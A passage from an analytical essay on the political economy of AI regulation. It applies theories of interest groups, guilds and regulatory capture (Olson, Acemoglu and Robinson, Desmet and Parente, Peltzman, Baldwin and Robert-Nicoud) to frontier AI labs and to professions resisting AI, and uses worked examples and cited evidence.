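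Unlike Olson, the political scientist Robert Putnam thinks that associations should help the economy, because they make people trust one another. *Groups, Growth and Trust* (Knack, 2003) tested both views across countries and found little support for Olson's and only mixed support for Putnam's. An earlier study of 29 market economies, *Does social capital have an economic payoff?* (1997), found no link between membership in formal groups and either trust or economic performance. Both studies measured how many people belong to groups, whereas Wilson and colleagues counted organisations. A choir with 200 members adds more to total membership than a lobby of ten cement companies, but Olson was worried about groups like the cement lobby. The membership studies and Wilson and colleagues could therefore both be right.

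*Interest associations and economic growth* (Unger and van Waarden, 1999) uses data on unions to show that counting organisations can also mislead. Britain had a quarter as many unions in 1985 as in 1920 because many had merged or dissolved, while the average union grew from 1,341 members in the 1890s to 26,887 in the early 1980s. The number of groups fell during decades of political stability, contrary to what Olson expected, but it is less clear that their influence fell. A merged union may be more powerful, or it may include so many workers that it has to care about the whole economy.

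Unger and van Waarden also doubt that war clears interest groups away. In a study of business associations in nine countries, the associations' average age in 1985 was 67 years in West Germany and 64 in Austria, compared with 58 in Britain and 54 in Sweden. War also created associations, because governments needed them to organise production. Canadians founded 15 national trade associations in 1910–14 and 49 in 1915–19. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the theory, but the ages include the years of any direct predecessor. An association that the Nazis dissolved and its members refounded in 1946 counts as old, even if it had lost its privileges in between.

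Even a reliable link between interest groups and slow growth would not show which causes which. Germany and Japan would probably have grown fast after 1945 whatever happened to their lobbies, because they were rebuilding. People may also organise because growth is slow and they fear losing what they have. Kenworthy (2009), in *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?*, calls Olson's hypothesis sensible but finds little evidence for it in the histories of rich countries. Hager (2020), in *Special Interest Groups and Growth*, combined the results of many statistical tests and suggested that the theory is too complex for such tests to settle. The evidence probably supports the claim that lobbying groups slow growth somewhat, but it is much weaker for the cause Olson proposed, which is that these groups multiply over time.

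### Voters with old skills

Olson did not give a mathematical model of when groups succeed in blocking a technology. *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992) presents a model in which nobody needs to lobby, because voters can block a technology themselves.

People in the model live for three periods. Someone who works with a technology for the first two periods can manage a business that uses it in the third, and managers earn more when they have more workers. Suppose a business's output is the square root of its number of workers and the manager keeps half of it. With four workers, output is 2 and the manager earns 1. If three of them leave to learn a newer technology, output falls to 1 and the manager earns 0.5. So managers, and middle-aged people who are about to become managers, vote for a tax high enough to stop anyone from adopting new technology. The young vote against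 it, as do older unskilled workers, who face less competition when some of the young leave to train. Whether the tax passes depends on how many voters already have skills in the old technology.

In the 1992 version, the economy either grows forever or stagnates forever, depending on its initial mix of skills. A later version, *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (1996), has a long cycle instead. People with a stake in the existing technology ban new technologies, and innovation resumes only as those people leave the economy.

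In the model, the winners cannot compensate the losers. Krusell and Rios-Rull acknowledge that such payments could fundamentally change its predictions, but they argue that governments can't always commit to making them. A typesetter whose job is about to disappear may reasonably prefer a ban on computerised typesetting to a politician's promise of a pension. Typesetters in several industrial countries did delay computerised typesetting for a while.

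### Rulers who fear losing power

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002) argues that groups block new technology to protect their political power rather than their income. A group powerful enough to keep a technology out could instead let it in and use that power to take some of the gains, so it has a good reason to refuse only if the technology threatens its power. British landowners supported industrialisation even though it reduced the value of their land, because they expected to remain in charge. The rulers of Austria-Hungary, by contrast, feared that railways would bring revolution.

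In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology, and citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. Replacing a ruler has a partly random cost, which the new technology lowers on average because economic change weakens the advantages of being in office. If the ruler has blocked the technology, citizens compare this cost with what they would gain from a successor who allows it. If the ruler has already allowed it, a successor offers no further gain, so citizens replace the ruler only if the cost is negative, for instance because the ruler is incompetent.

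The table applies these rules to a technology that would raise output by 10 percent and halve the ruler's advantage in office.

| Ruler's advantage in office | Risk of losing power after allowing the technology | Risk after blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.05) | 45% | 50% |
| Moderate (0.3) | 20% | 0% |
| Strong (0.6) | 0% | 0% |

*Calculated from the formulas of Acemoglu and Robinson*

The weak ruler is a little safer allowing the technology. The strong ruler is safe either way and gains a richer country to tax by allowing it. Only the ruler in the middle has something to lose, and so a reason to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson add that foreign threats make rulers less likely to block technology, and suggest this is why Russia began to industrialise after its defeat in the Crimean War. A government afraid of losing an AI race with China has a similar reason not to obstruct the labs.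 That may be part of why several of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues saw companies using the race as an argument.

### Guilds and the size of the market

A craft guild was an association of people in one trade, usually in one city, that controlled who could practise the trade and often how they did it. *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Desmet and Parente, 2013) describes English woollen workers who fought machines for finishing cloth and preparing wool. The West of England, where resistance was fierce, lost its lead in woollen cloth to a part of Yorkshire that had no organised guilds to stop the machines.

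Desmet and Parente tried to explain why guilds formed and why they disappeared. In their model, a new machine has a fixed cost and lets a firm replace skilled workers with cheaper unskilled ones. Larger markets have more competition, which lowers profit margins, so firms have to sell more to survive. A firm that sells more can spread the cost of a machine over more goods.

Suppose a machine costs 100 and saves 1 on each piece of cloth, and defeating a guild costs a further 150. A firm that sells 80 pieces would lose money on the machine, so its workers don't need a guild. A firm that sells 200 pieces would gain 100 from the machine, which isn't enough to pay for defeating a guild, so its workers benefit from forming one. A firm that sells 300 pieces would gain 200 and could pay to defeat a guild, so its workers don't organise. Resistance therefore first rises and then falls as the market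 grows.

To test this, Desmet and Parente used data on 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century, and measured the size of each city's market by its population. They estimated how the chance that a city had at least one guild changed with the logarithm of its population and with the square of that logarithm. A negative coefficient on the square means the curve eventually bends downward. When they allowed for differences between half-centuries, this coefficient was −0.501 with a standard error of 0.191, which clearly supports the theory. When they also allowed for differences between the Italian states, it shrank to −0.186 with a standard error of 0.202, which could easily be chance. It was somewhat stronger when they used only the years with actual population figures and left out the estimates for the years in between.

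Another reason for caution is that the falling side of the curve, where guilds become less common, depends on a few large cities. The curve's estimated peak is between 60,000 and 100,000 people, depending on how Desmet and Parente average the data, while the average city with a guild had about 35,000. The data also show only whether a guild existed, not whether it blocked anything.

Where the data give a reason for a guild's disappearance, the state had abolished it in 90 percent of cases, which is also a problem for Desmet and Parente's argument. They reply that governments could not have done this if growing industries had not already weakened the guilds. But many historians think that Enlightenment ideas changed what governments wanted, and the Italian data can't rule that out. Governments clearly did often decide the outcome. Desmet and Parente note in a VoxEU article that Britain sent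 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines in 1811–13.

Economic growth did directly affect resistance to technology in this history. Desmet and Parente cite the historians S. R. Epstein and Maarten Prak, who found that guilds, which Epstein called "recession cartels", resisted new technology more in economic downturns. In the West of England, workers stopped resisting one of the wool machines in 1795, during a trade boom. These cases are better evidence that slow growth encourages groups to block technology than Olson's theory is. However, they concern workers who feared for their jobs, and a company that wants weaker safety rules has different reasons.

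### Competition between cities

Desmet and Parente later revised their explanation. With the economic historian Avner Greif, they pointed out that China had larger markets than England but industrialised much later. *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2018) argues that what mattered was competition between the cities where guilds held power.

In the new model, a guild covers a whole trade in a city, not just a single firm. Suppose the people of an isolated city spend 1,000 a year on cloth regardless of how weavers make it. One workshop with a new machine could take customers from the others, but if all the workshops adopt it, they still share the same 1,000. The industry has no extra revenue to compensate its skilled weavers, so their guild continues to resist. A bigger city has a bigger cloth industry, but it also has more weavers to compensate.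 If the workshops can sell to a neighbouring city and take 500 from its weavers, they can use that money to compensate their own. The neighbouring city's weavers also lose customers by resisting the machine.

England's cities came much closer together in this sense. In 1700 the average English city had 1,300 people living in other cities within 20 kilometres, and by 1800 it had about 74,000. China was about 200 years behind on such measures at the end of the nineteenth century. Industrialisation must have caused some of the English increase, because most of it came after 1750, but a smaller increase had begun well before then.

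The best example is the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth. Shearers, who did this work by hand, used court cases, strikes and violence to keep the machine out of most of the West of England for nearly two decades. Resistance was weakest in Gloucester, where mill owners began to use the machine on rough cloth in 1794. The shearers in Wiltshire and Somerset eventually gave up because the cheaper Gloucester mills were taking their business.

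Desmet and colleagues also found that guilds could change their purpose. Of 639 early English guilds whose rules survive, most of them founded before 1492, only 110 regulated their members' work. The others regulated matters such as religious ceremonies and mutual aid. By the seventeenth century, craft guilds mostly served to protect their members' income. So a society with many associations can become more resistant to technology without founding new ones, and counting groups may miss the main change. Modern professional bodies that have spent decades on training and ethics could change in the same way if AI began to take their members' work.

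### Where the labs and the professions fit

Frontier labs are so few and so rich that they do not need decades of stability to organise. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and both were trying to influence laws within a few years. They can also decide quickly, because a chief executive can commit a company in an afternoon. They have to bargain with one another only when they want a joint position, such as through a trade association. Olson's theory of small groups explains the labs' influence well, but his theory of gradual accumulation hardly applies to them.

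In the guild models, the labs resemble the mill owners, who have the new technology and gain when others fail to block it. Desmet and Parente's firms sometimes defeat a guild by winning government support, and the technology then makes the average household richer. But a company that can afford to defeat a guild can also afford to fight a safety rule. A fast-growing AI industry could therefore free the rules from the professions' influence while making them more vulnerable to the labs', and someone who watched only the professions would conclude that capture was declining.

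The professions are closer to the guilds, since many already have associations, licensing laws and long experience with legislators. An April 2026 essay on Econlib, which applies Olson to AI, uses the example of German tax consultants, who have a reason to oppose simpler tax law because they profit from its complexity. If AI can prepare a tax return for a fraction of the price, their revenue falls and they have less money for lobbying. The essay predicts that they will fight before this happens, by demanding that a certified human review every tax return before it is valid. They would probably defend this with arguments about privacy or liability. The essay is opinion, not a study, but its prediction follows closely from Olson's view that coalitions slow the adoption of technology.

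Some American states already have rules like this for psychotherapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada were among the first states to pass AI therapy laws, in 2025, and Colorado, Maine and Tennessee followed in 2026, according to *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

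California came close to passing its own law in 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 903 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*). According to Ibarra (2026), in *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, the bill would have banned companies from advertising chatbots as therapy, and its author, state senator Steve Padilla, wanted AI to be able to help clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy. It would also have required a licensed professional to validate advice from an AI system (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*), which is nearly the same as the human review in the tax example.

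These rules protect therapists from a cheap competitor, but they meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture only if therapists' associations helped to bring them about and the public is worse served as a result. The effect on the public is hard to judge. A chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal person can do terrible harm, but some people who lose access to a chatbot can't afford a therapist and will get no help. The laws are good evidence that legal limits on who may practise a profession can keep AI out of it, but not that the profession captured the legislators.

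The California veto would fit the guild model, since many of the richest AI companies are based there and could best afford to resist such a bill. But one veto is very weak evidence, and a governor can veto a bill for many other reasons.

### Whether AI could outrun both

Fast progress in AI capabilities should make detailed rules less useful to the coalitions that rely on them. If a medical association spends two years negotiating a list of tasks that AI may perform, the list will be out of date when it appears. But a rule that requires a licensed human's signature applies to the AI of 2030 just as it does to the AI of 2026, and it protects more income as AI gets better, because machines would otherwise do more of the work. So professions that expect rapid progress have good reason to ask early for simple, broad rules.

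The growth of the AI industry, by contrast, determines how much companies can spend to overcome resistance. If defeating the tax consultants' lobby would cost $500 million, companies that expect to make $200 million from AI tax software would leave the lobby alone, while companies that expect to make $2 billion would fight it. If the guild model is right, professions would block the most when AI is good enough to threaten their income but not yet profitable enough for companies to fund a political fight. That sounds more like the slow-growth AI economy than the fast one. The later guild study adds the condition that customers must be able to go elsewhere. If every state had the same licensing rule, more profitable AI would not draw customers away from the professions, though it would still give companies more money to fight the rule.

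Economic growth affects whether the winners could compensate the losers. If AI adds 1 percent to a $30 trillion economy, there is an extra $300 billion a year to divide, and if it adds 10 percent, there is $3 trillion. The larger sum makes it much easier, in principle, to buy out the professions. But someone has to promise the money and then pay it, perhaps for decades, to people who have lost their jobs and can no longer threaten to stop working, so the professions might well prefer to keep the ban.

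Fast growth could also lead to more blocking if it threatens many occupations at once. If AI threatens translators this year and accountants in ten years, each group has to fight alone. But if it threatens half of all workers within five years, they may form a majority of voters, which is enough to block a technology in Krusell and Rios-Rull's model. None of the guild studies covers this case, because eighteenth-century machines threatened one trade at a time.

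Rapid progress threatens the leading AI lab more than it threatens the industry's influence. The lab with the best model today may be third next year, so it has less time to turn its lead into favourable rules. But whichever labs are ahead will want light penalties and few limits on releasing models, and a new leader benefits from any favourable rules the old one secured.

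## How regulators divide an industry's gains in good times and bad

A regulator who gave the leading labs everything they wanted would lose the support of everyone else. Stigler paid little attention to this limit, but his student Sam Peltzman built a formal model around it in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). He concluded that regulators favor an industry more when it is struggling than when it is thriving. If that is true of AI, a boom should weaken the labs' influence over their regulators.

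### A regulator who needs two kinds of support

Peltzman's regulator sets the price of an industry's product to win as much political support as possible. Support, M(p, π), falls as the price p rises, because customers resent paying more. It rises with the industry's profit π, because firms reward politicians who make them richer. The regulator can't choose price and profit separately, because profit depends on the price and on production costs c, or π = f(p, c). Peltzman also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the tenth million dollars of profit wins less support than the first.

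A price cut pleases customers but costs firms some profit. The regulator keeps cutting until the two effects on support are equal, which happens when

−(∂M/∂p) ÷ (∂f/∂p) = ∂M/∂π

The left-hand side is the support the regulator gains from customers by cutting the price slightly, for each dollar of profit firms lose. The right-hand side is the support the regulator gains from firms when they earn one more dollar of profit. The regulator could gain support by cutting the price if the left side were larger, or by raising it if the right side were larger.

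Suppose a monopoly has no costs and sells 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. It earns the most, $2,500, at a price of $50. A cut to $45 saves every customer $5 a unit and costs the firm only $25 in total, while a cut from $25 to $20 costs it $275. Because the first cuts cost the firm so little, a regulator who gets any credit from customers will never leave the price at $50. The industry gets its ideal price only if customers don't object to higher prices at all, and customers get the lowest possible price only if firms offer no support in return for profit.

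Capture in this model is therefore normally partial. When costs fall or demand grows, the regulator has more to share out and tends to give firms higher profits and customers lower prices at the same time. Peltzman expected the most profitable regulated firms to have the lowest prices, and thought that anyone who took high profits as proof of capture would be misled.

### Why slumps help producers

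The effect of a slump is easiest to see when a firm's fixed costs, such as rent, rise. An unregulated monopoly would keep its price the same, because that price would still earn the most profit. Peltzman's regulator would raise the price, because the firm is now poorer and an extra dollar of profit wins more support from it than before. Customers would therefore pay part of the increase in rent. If the rent fell, the regulator would cut the price and pass part of the firm's gain to its customers.

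Peltzman therefore predicted that regulation would favor producers more in depressions and consumers more in expansions. His example was the National Recovery Administration, which let American industries coordinate prices in the 1930s. He thought the purpose of antitrust laws changes with the economy, though people often regard the agency as a betrayal of them. He expected tariffs to follow the same pattern, with freer trade when demand grows.

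Peltzman also predicted that growing industries would attract more regulation, because there is more to redistribute. He listed electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, natural gas in the 1950s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He called the pattern suggestive and rightly said that it needed a systematic test, since he could have picked the cases that fit. AI arguably belongs on the list now. But the model also implies that an industry with a few competing firms, such as the frontier AI labs, is less attractive to regulate than a monopoly or a highly competitive industry, because its price is already between the monopoly and competitive levels.

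### When the boom prediction fails

Suppose an industry's firms hold 50, the public holds 50, and a regulator can move money between them without waste. The regulator seeks the most support, which is √(firms) + √(public) and is highest when both sides have the same amount. In a normal year, the regulator does nothing. If a slump cuts the firms to 10, the regulator moves 20 from the public to the firms, leaving each side with 30. If a boom lifts the firms to 90, it moves 20 from the firms to the public, leaving each side with 70.

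If the firms' support counts for more, we can represent this by multiplying √(firms) by a weight a. The regulator then gives the firms a² for every 1 that the public gets. With a weight of 1.5, the split is 2.25 to 1.

| | Firms and public before | After, a = 1 | Moved to firms | After, a = 1.5 | Moved to firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 10 and 50 | 30 and 30 | 20 | 42 and 18 | 32 |
| Normal year | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 69 and 31 | 19 |
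| Boom | 90 and 50 | 70 and 70 | −20 | 97 and 43 | 7 |

In the boom, firms start with 1.8 times as much as the public. If the weight a is above about 1.34 (so that a² is greater than 1.8), the regulator moves money to the firms even though they are already richer. With a weight of 1.5, the firms end up with about 97 and the public with 43.

An industry with a constant weight of 1.5 still fits Peltzman's prediction, because the regulator helps it less as it prospers: 32 in the slump, 19 in the normal year and 7 in the boom. The prediction can fail if the boom makes the industry more influential. If its weight rises from 1 in the normal year to 1.5 in the boom, the help it gets rises from 0 to 7, on top of the 40 it has just earned. The prediction therefore holds only if influence, measured here by a², grows more slowly than profit. This threshold comes from using square roots, and another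 formula would give a different one.

Peltzman explicitly set aside the question of which groups are powerful and derived his results assuming that their relative strength does not change. That is a very big assumption for AI, since companies can spend profits on politics and governments may come to depend on the industry's investment.

### Oil, trucks and telephones

Oil companies are a good test because they went from needing protection to receiving a windfall. The import quota that Stigler described kept their prices up while cheap foreign oil threatened them. In the 1970s the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC, sharply raised world prices, which made American oil far more valuable. *Summary of the Papers* (Baily, 1989) reports how Peltzman later interpreted what followed. The government held down the price of American oil, and when it lifted the ceilings in 1980 it taxed the companies on the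 gap between the market price and a base price. The companies still kept larger profits than before, so they shared only part of their windfall with the public. The timing is imperfect evidence, because President Nixon's general price freeze of 1971 had covered oil before the largest increases.

Other industries fit less well. According to Baily, regulation was giving unionised truckers a wage premium of more than 30 percent, and the premium was still growing when Congress deregulated trucking. In long-distance telephone service, microwave technology made competition practical and the regulator let competitors in, which looks more like serving the public. Peltzman thought that airlines fitted his theory because regulation had stopped benefiting them by the time it ended. When he presented the paper, Roger Noll and Michael Levine argued instead that the airlines' benefits had been rising.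 A handful of case studies will not settle the matter if experts can't agree on whether an industry was gaining or losing from its regulation.

### Trade barriers over the business cycle

Trade policy allows a better test because governments record every new barrier. The usual barrier in rich countries is an antidumping duty, which a government puts on imports it considers unfairly cheap and harmful to domestic producers. Michael Knetter and Thomas Prusa (2003) studied antidumping cases in the United States, Canada, Australia and the EU from 1980 to 1998. According to *Can Macroeconomic Factors Predict Antidumping Filings in the United States?*, they found that a drop of one standard deviation in economic growth led to 23 percent more filings. The same review cites a smaller effect from Robert Feinberg (2005), who found that an extra percentage point of growth over three years reduced filings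 by 2 percent.

In *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates*, Bown and Crowley (2013) counted the imported products that came under new investigation for temporary trade barriers each quarter from 1988 to the autumn of 2008 in the United States, the EU, Australia, Canada and South Korea. When the yearly change in unemployment was one standard deviation higher (about 0.9 percentage points), governments opened investigations into 52 percent more products in the next quarter. When economic growth was one standard deviation lower (2.3 points), the increase was only 18 percent. Rising unemployment therefore seems to matter more than slower growth.

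These results agree with the slump prediction, but they don't show that it holds for the reason Peltzman gave. A government can impose antidumping duties only if imports have injured a domestic industry, and injury is easier to prove in a recession, so the number of cases could rise even if officials applied the law the same way. Bown and Crowley also quote an objection from Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger to the idea that political pressure explains the pattern. Firms that compete with imports push harder for tariffs in a recession, but other firms, which may want less protection, are suffering too. An explanation based on political pressure has to show why the first group wins in recessions and not in booms.

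The pattern mostly did not hold in the recession of 2008–09, its most demanding test. Bown and Crowley used estimates from earlier years to predict how many investigations governments would open, given how much unemployment rose and trade partners' economies shrank. The United States opened about one-sixteenth as many as predicted, and the EU just over one-eighth. Exchange rates explain part of the gap. The other main reason is that governments, which had previously targeted countries with weak economies, stopped doing so.

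Rose (2013), in *The March of an Economic Idea?*, goes further and argues that protection has not risen in recessions since the Second World War. Rose tested six measures of protection against five measures of the business cycle, using data from more than 180 countries over 40 years. Only two of the 30 results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two. Rose also found no rise in protection around the time of 327 deep recessions. The pattern may have existed earlier. American tariffs tended to be high when unemployment was high between 1890 and 1939 (a correlation of 0.35), but low when unemployment was high between 1950 and 2010 (−0.44). Evidence of the pattern in other countries before the First World War is strong in three-year averages but weak in annual data.

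The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bown and Crowley studied a few rich economies by quarter and by trading partner, so they could detect short-lived changes that annual data from many countries would hide. Rose found no systematic difference between rich and poor countries, which is evidence against the idea that only rich countries behave as Peltzman predicted. Rose credits the change since the early twentieth century to economists, who overwhelmingly dislike protection, but concedes that there is no direct evidence for this. Slumps probably bring somewhat more protection in some rich economies, but other factors can easily outweigh the effect.

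### Safety inspectors and financial regulators

AI regulators deal with safety and disclosure, so studies of enforcement are more relevant than studies of tariffs. Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, examined 1.6 million American workplace inspections from 1990 to 2010. State inspectors found fewer violations, and fewer serious ones, as unemployment rose, and they responded more to the local economy than federal inspectors did. This fits the slump prediction and suggests that an agency further from the local economy is less likely to go easy on firms in a slump, although state and federal agencies differ in other ways too.

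*Economic Conditions And The SECs Enforcement Process* counts the lawsuits that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, announced between 1972 and 1991. It finds more intense enforcement in downturns. Companies also break more reporting rules in downturns, so the agency could have become more lenient toward each violation and still announced more cases. The study is evidence against a simple rule that regulators side with business in bad times, but it can't show how strict the agency was.

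A regulator's strictness is easier to measure when another body decides what it should consider. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends safety measures without regard to cost. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to weigh costs against benefits, decides whether to adopt them. In a preliminary draft, *Is Regulatory Rulemaking State-Contingent?*, Barrage (2014) finds that the FAA adopted more of the recommendations after years in which the airline industry had grown faster. An extra eight percentage points of growth raised the share adopted by an estimated 2 to 3 percentage points. That is a small change compared with the share of FAA responses the board has rated acceptable, which is about 80 percent on average.

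Barrage's result is the closest to what Peltzman's theory implies for AI safety, because it concerns safety rules and the growth of the industry itself. But a regulator that honestly compared costs and benefits, without seeking anyone's support, could make the same decisions. A growing airline can afford new equipment more easily, and if it carries more passengers, the equipment protects more people. *Should Regulation Be Countercyclical?* adds that governments might reasonably relax rules in a recession to protect jobs, although tax cuts or lower interest rates would normally do this more efficiently. Leniency in a slump is therefore not enough to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

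### From prices to AI safety

The bodies that oversee frontier labs do not set the price of AI, so the nearest substitute for price in Peltzman's model is the amount of risk they allow. A lab that is allowed to skip a month of testing saves money and releases its model sooner, much as a monopoly gains from a higher price, and the public bears the added risk.

Customers notice a price increase when they pay the bill, but almost nobody would notice if a lab tested its model less thoroughly. The lab can often keep its test results secret. If the public can't tell a safer model from a more dangerous one, a regulator who insists on more testing gets no credit and loses the lab's support. Under Peltzman's formula, a regulator in this extreme case would give the industry everything it wants in slumps and booms alike, so faster growth would not help the public unless something, such as a serious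 accident, made the risk visible.

The model also leaves out harm to anyone whose support the regulator doesn't need. An American or European regulator may allow an AI system that criminals use against hospitals in a third country, where the patients can't vote in American or European elections. Children and future generations can't vote either. If the worked example included a third group that held 50 and had no political influence, the regulator would take all 50 and share it between the firms and the voters. The firms and the voters would each end up with 55 in a slump and 95 in a boom, and the third group would have nothing in either case. Growth changes how the influential groups divide the gains, but it doesn't protect people without influence.

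Voters may take their share of a boom in a form that does nothing for safety. The same person may want cheap AI as a customer and careful testing as a bystander. A government could tax the labs' windfall, as the United States did with oil, or press the labs to offer free services, while leaving safety rules as weak as before. Either policy would fit Peltzman's prediction for expansions well. The labs might even accept the tax if it cost them less than delaying the release of their models.

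The model leaves out the fact that safety rules can also act as entry barriers. In a later comment on pollution controls, Peltzman discussed two other economists' attempt to find hidden gains for producers in rules that seem to hurt them. If a stricter AI rule in a boom had such gains, it would look like protection for the public while also raising the leading labs' profits, and the model's division between producers and consumers would no longer hold.

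Peltzman's theory is about how much an industry has to divide, so the AI industry's growth is more relevant than the whole economy's. But the labs could prosper at other people's expense. If AI lifted the firms in the example from 50 to 90 while job losses cut the public from 50 to 30, an even split would move 30 to the public instead of 20. The firms' weight would have to exceed about 1.73, not 1.34, before regulators moved money from the public to the firms. A boom that makes many voters poorer should therefore produce more pressure to redistribute, provided those voters keep their political influence.

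All this evidence comes from ordinary business cycles, in which growth changes by a few percentage points for a year or two. Growth in a fast-growing AI economy would be far outside that range, and for much longer. Bown and Crowley's estimates fit two decades of ordinary cycles fairly well but overpredicted American trade barriers by a factor of 16 in one unusually deep recession. Estimates from normal times would probably be no more accurate in an economy growing at 10 or 20 percent a year.

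Governments could test the prediction for AI by copying the arrangement in aviation. An independent body would publish recommendations after each serious AI incident, and the regulator would have to respond to every one. Researchers could then track whether the share of recommendations the regulator adopted rose or fell as the labs' revenues grew. A falling share would suggest that the labs' influence was growing faster than their profits, although the recommendations might also have become more expensive to carry out.

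## How market entry decides whether lobbying pays

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007) argue in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* that struggling industries get help because their firms can keep the profits it brings, whereas Peltzman explained this help by what the regulator gains from giving it. When a favourable rule raises profits in a growing industry, new firms enter and compete the extra profit away. In a declining industry, nobody wants to enter, so the existing firms keep the extra profit and have more reason to lobby for it. On this theory, whether lobbying pays for the leading AI labs depends on how fast their industry is growing and how easily new developers can enter it.

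### Why declining industries lobby harder

When Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud wrote, the most protected industries in the United States and Europe were farming, textiles, clothing, footwear, steel and shipbuilding, all of which had been declining for decades. This is odd, because growing industries have more money to spend on lobbying, and politicians should value it just as much.

The explanation depends on sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and has no other use. The table shows what it earns over its lifetime, after running costs, with and without a favourable rule worth 35.

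| Industry | Cost of entry | Earnings without the rule | Earnings with the rule | Owner's lasting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 100 | 60 | 95 | 35 |
| Expanding | 100 | 100 | 135, then back to 100 | 0 |
| Expanding, with a barrier | 150 | 100 | 135 | 35 |

In the declining industry, nobody will spend 100 to build a plant that earns 95, so the owner keeps the whole gain of 35. In the expanding industry, a plant that earns 135 is worth building for 100. Newcomers build more plants and prices fall until each plant earns 100 again, so the owner who paid for the lobbying has no lasting gain. But if a newcomer has to spend 150, perhaps because of a costly licence, nobody will enter to earn 135 and the owner keeps the gain.

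Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model adds the fact that an industry's fortunes change. Each industry switches at random between high and low demand. If r is the interest rate, λ the yearly chance of a switch, and b a firm's yearly profit after lobbying costs, then the value V of a firm in each state satisfies

rV(low) = b(low) + λ[V(high) − V(low)]

rV(high) = b(high) − λ[V(high) − V(low)]

New firms enter when demand is high until the value of a firm, V(high), equals the cost of entry. Suppose entry costs 100, the interest rate is 10 percent, and demand has a 20 percent chance of switching each year. A firm that earns 4 a year while demand is low is worth 80 during that period. If lobbying raises those earnings to 7, the firm is worth 90, which is still too little to attract a newcomer. But because investors expect this help, more firms enter when demand is high. A firm now has to earn only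 12 a year in that period to be worth 100, down from 14 without lobbying. Lobbying when demand is low therefore benefits whoever owns a firm when demand falls, but people who invest when demand is high earn only a normal return on average.

The same reasoning explains why firms fight harder against losses than for gains. Suppose a new safety rule costs each plant in the expanding industry 20. Earnings fall from 100 to 80, and the existing owners bear the loss because they can't get their money back by leaving. Unlike a gain of 20, which would attract newcomers, the loss keeps them away until demand grows enough to bring earnings back to 100. Fast growth shortens the loss, so a company in a booming industry should mind a costly rule less than a company in a stagnant one.

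Two features of the model make its prediction less certain. It assumes that newcomers arrive instantly, but a company whose rivals need two years to build a plant can profit from a favourable rule for two years. The model also allows an outcome in which every industry lobbies. If firms lobbied during a boom, the extra profit would draw in more firms, and all of them would lose money if the lobbying stopped. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud think this outcome unlikely, because it leaves firms no better off in good times and worse off in bad times. Newcomers may also benefit from the favourable rule for a while without helping to pay for the lobbying, which makes lobbying in a boom even less attractive.

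Plenty of evidence shows that declining industries get more protection, but much of it fits other explanations equally well. Voters may feel sorry for steelworkers, and trade law often requires an industry to prove that imports have harmed it. A better test is whether firms with large sunk costs lobby more when demand falls. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud describe early results from their work with Virginia Di Ninio on American lobbying. Falling demand alone had no clear effect on lobbying spending, but combined with large sunk costs it was associated with more lobbying. The theory predicts this, but the support is weak because the association appeared in only some versions of the analysis.

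### What a booming industry would lobby for

When new firms can't enter, every industry in the model lobbies, whether demand is high or low. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud therefore warn against combining protection with limits on entry. They mention medicine as an industry that can keep its gains from lobbying even while it grows, because the profession controls the standards that newcomers have to meet.

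The plant example also shows why companies in a fast-growing industry should care mainly about keeping rivals out, as Stigler expected. Suppose the cost of entry rises to 150 and demand grows until each plant earns 150 without any other help. The barrier has given the existing owners 50. A further favour worth 35 would attract newcomers again, so it isn't worth lobbying for. Companies in a declining industry should be happy with subsidies, tax breaks or weaker rules. Which kind of lobbying would pay for AI companies depends on how hard it is to enter their market.

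### Whether newcomers can reach the AI frontier

The AI industry is expanding. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). In the simplest version of the theory, growth like this should attract so many competitors that lobbying for favours isn't worth the money.

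Competitors are arriving, many of them with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). He puts the price of a typical leading open-weight model about 15 percent below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90 percent below. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's rapid growth.

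Estimates of how far these models lag behind the best closed ones vary with the test:

| Estimate | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months |

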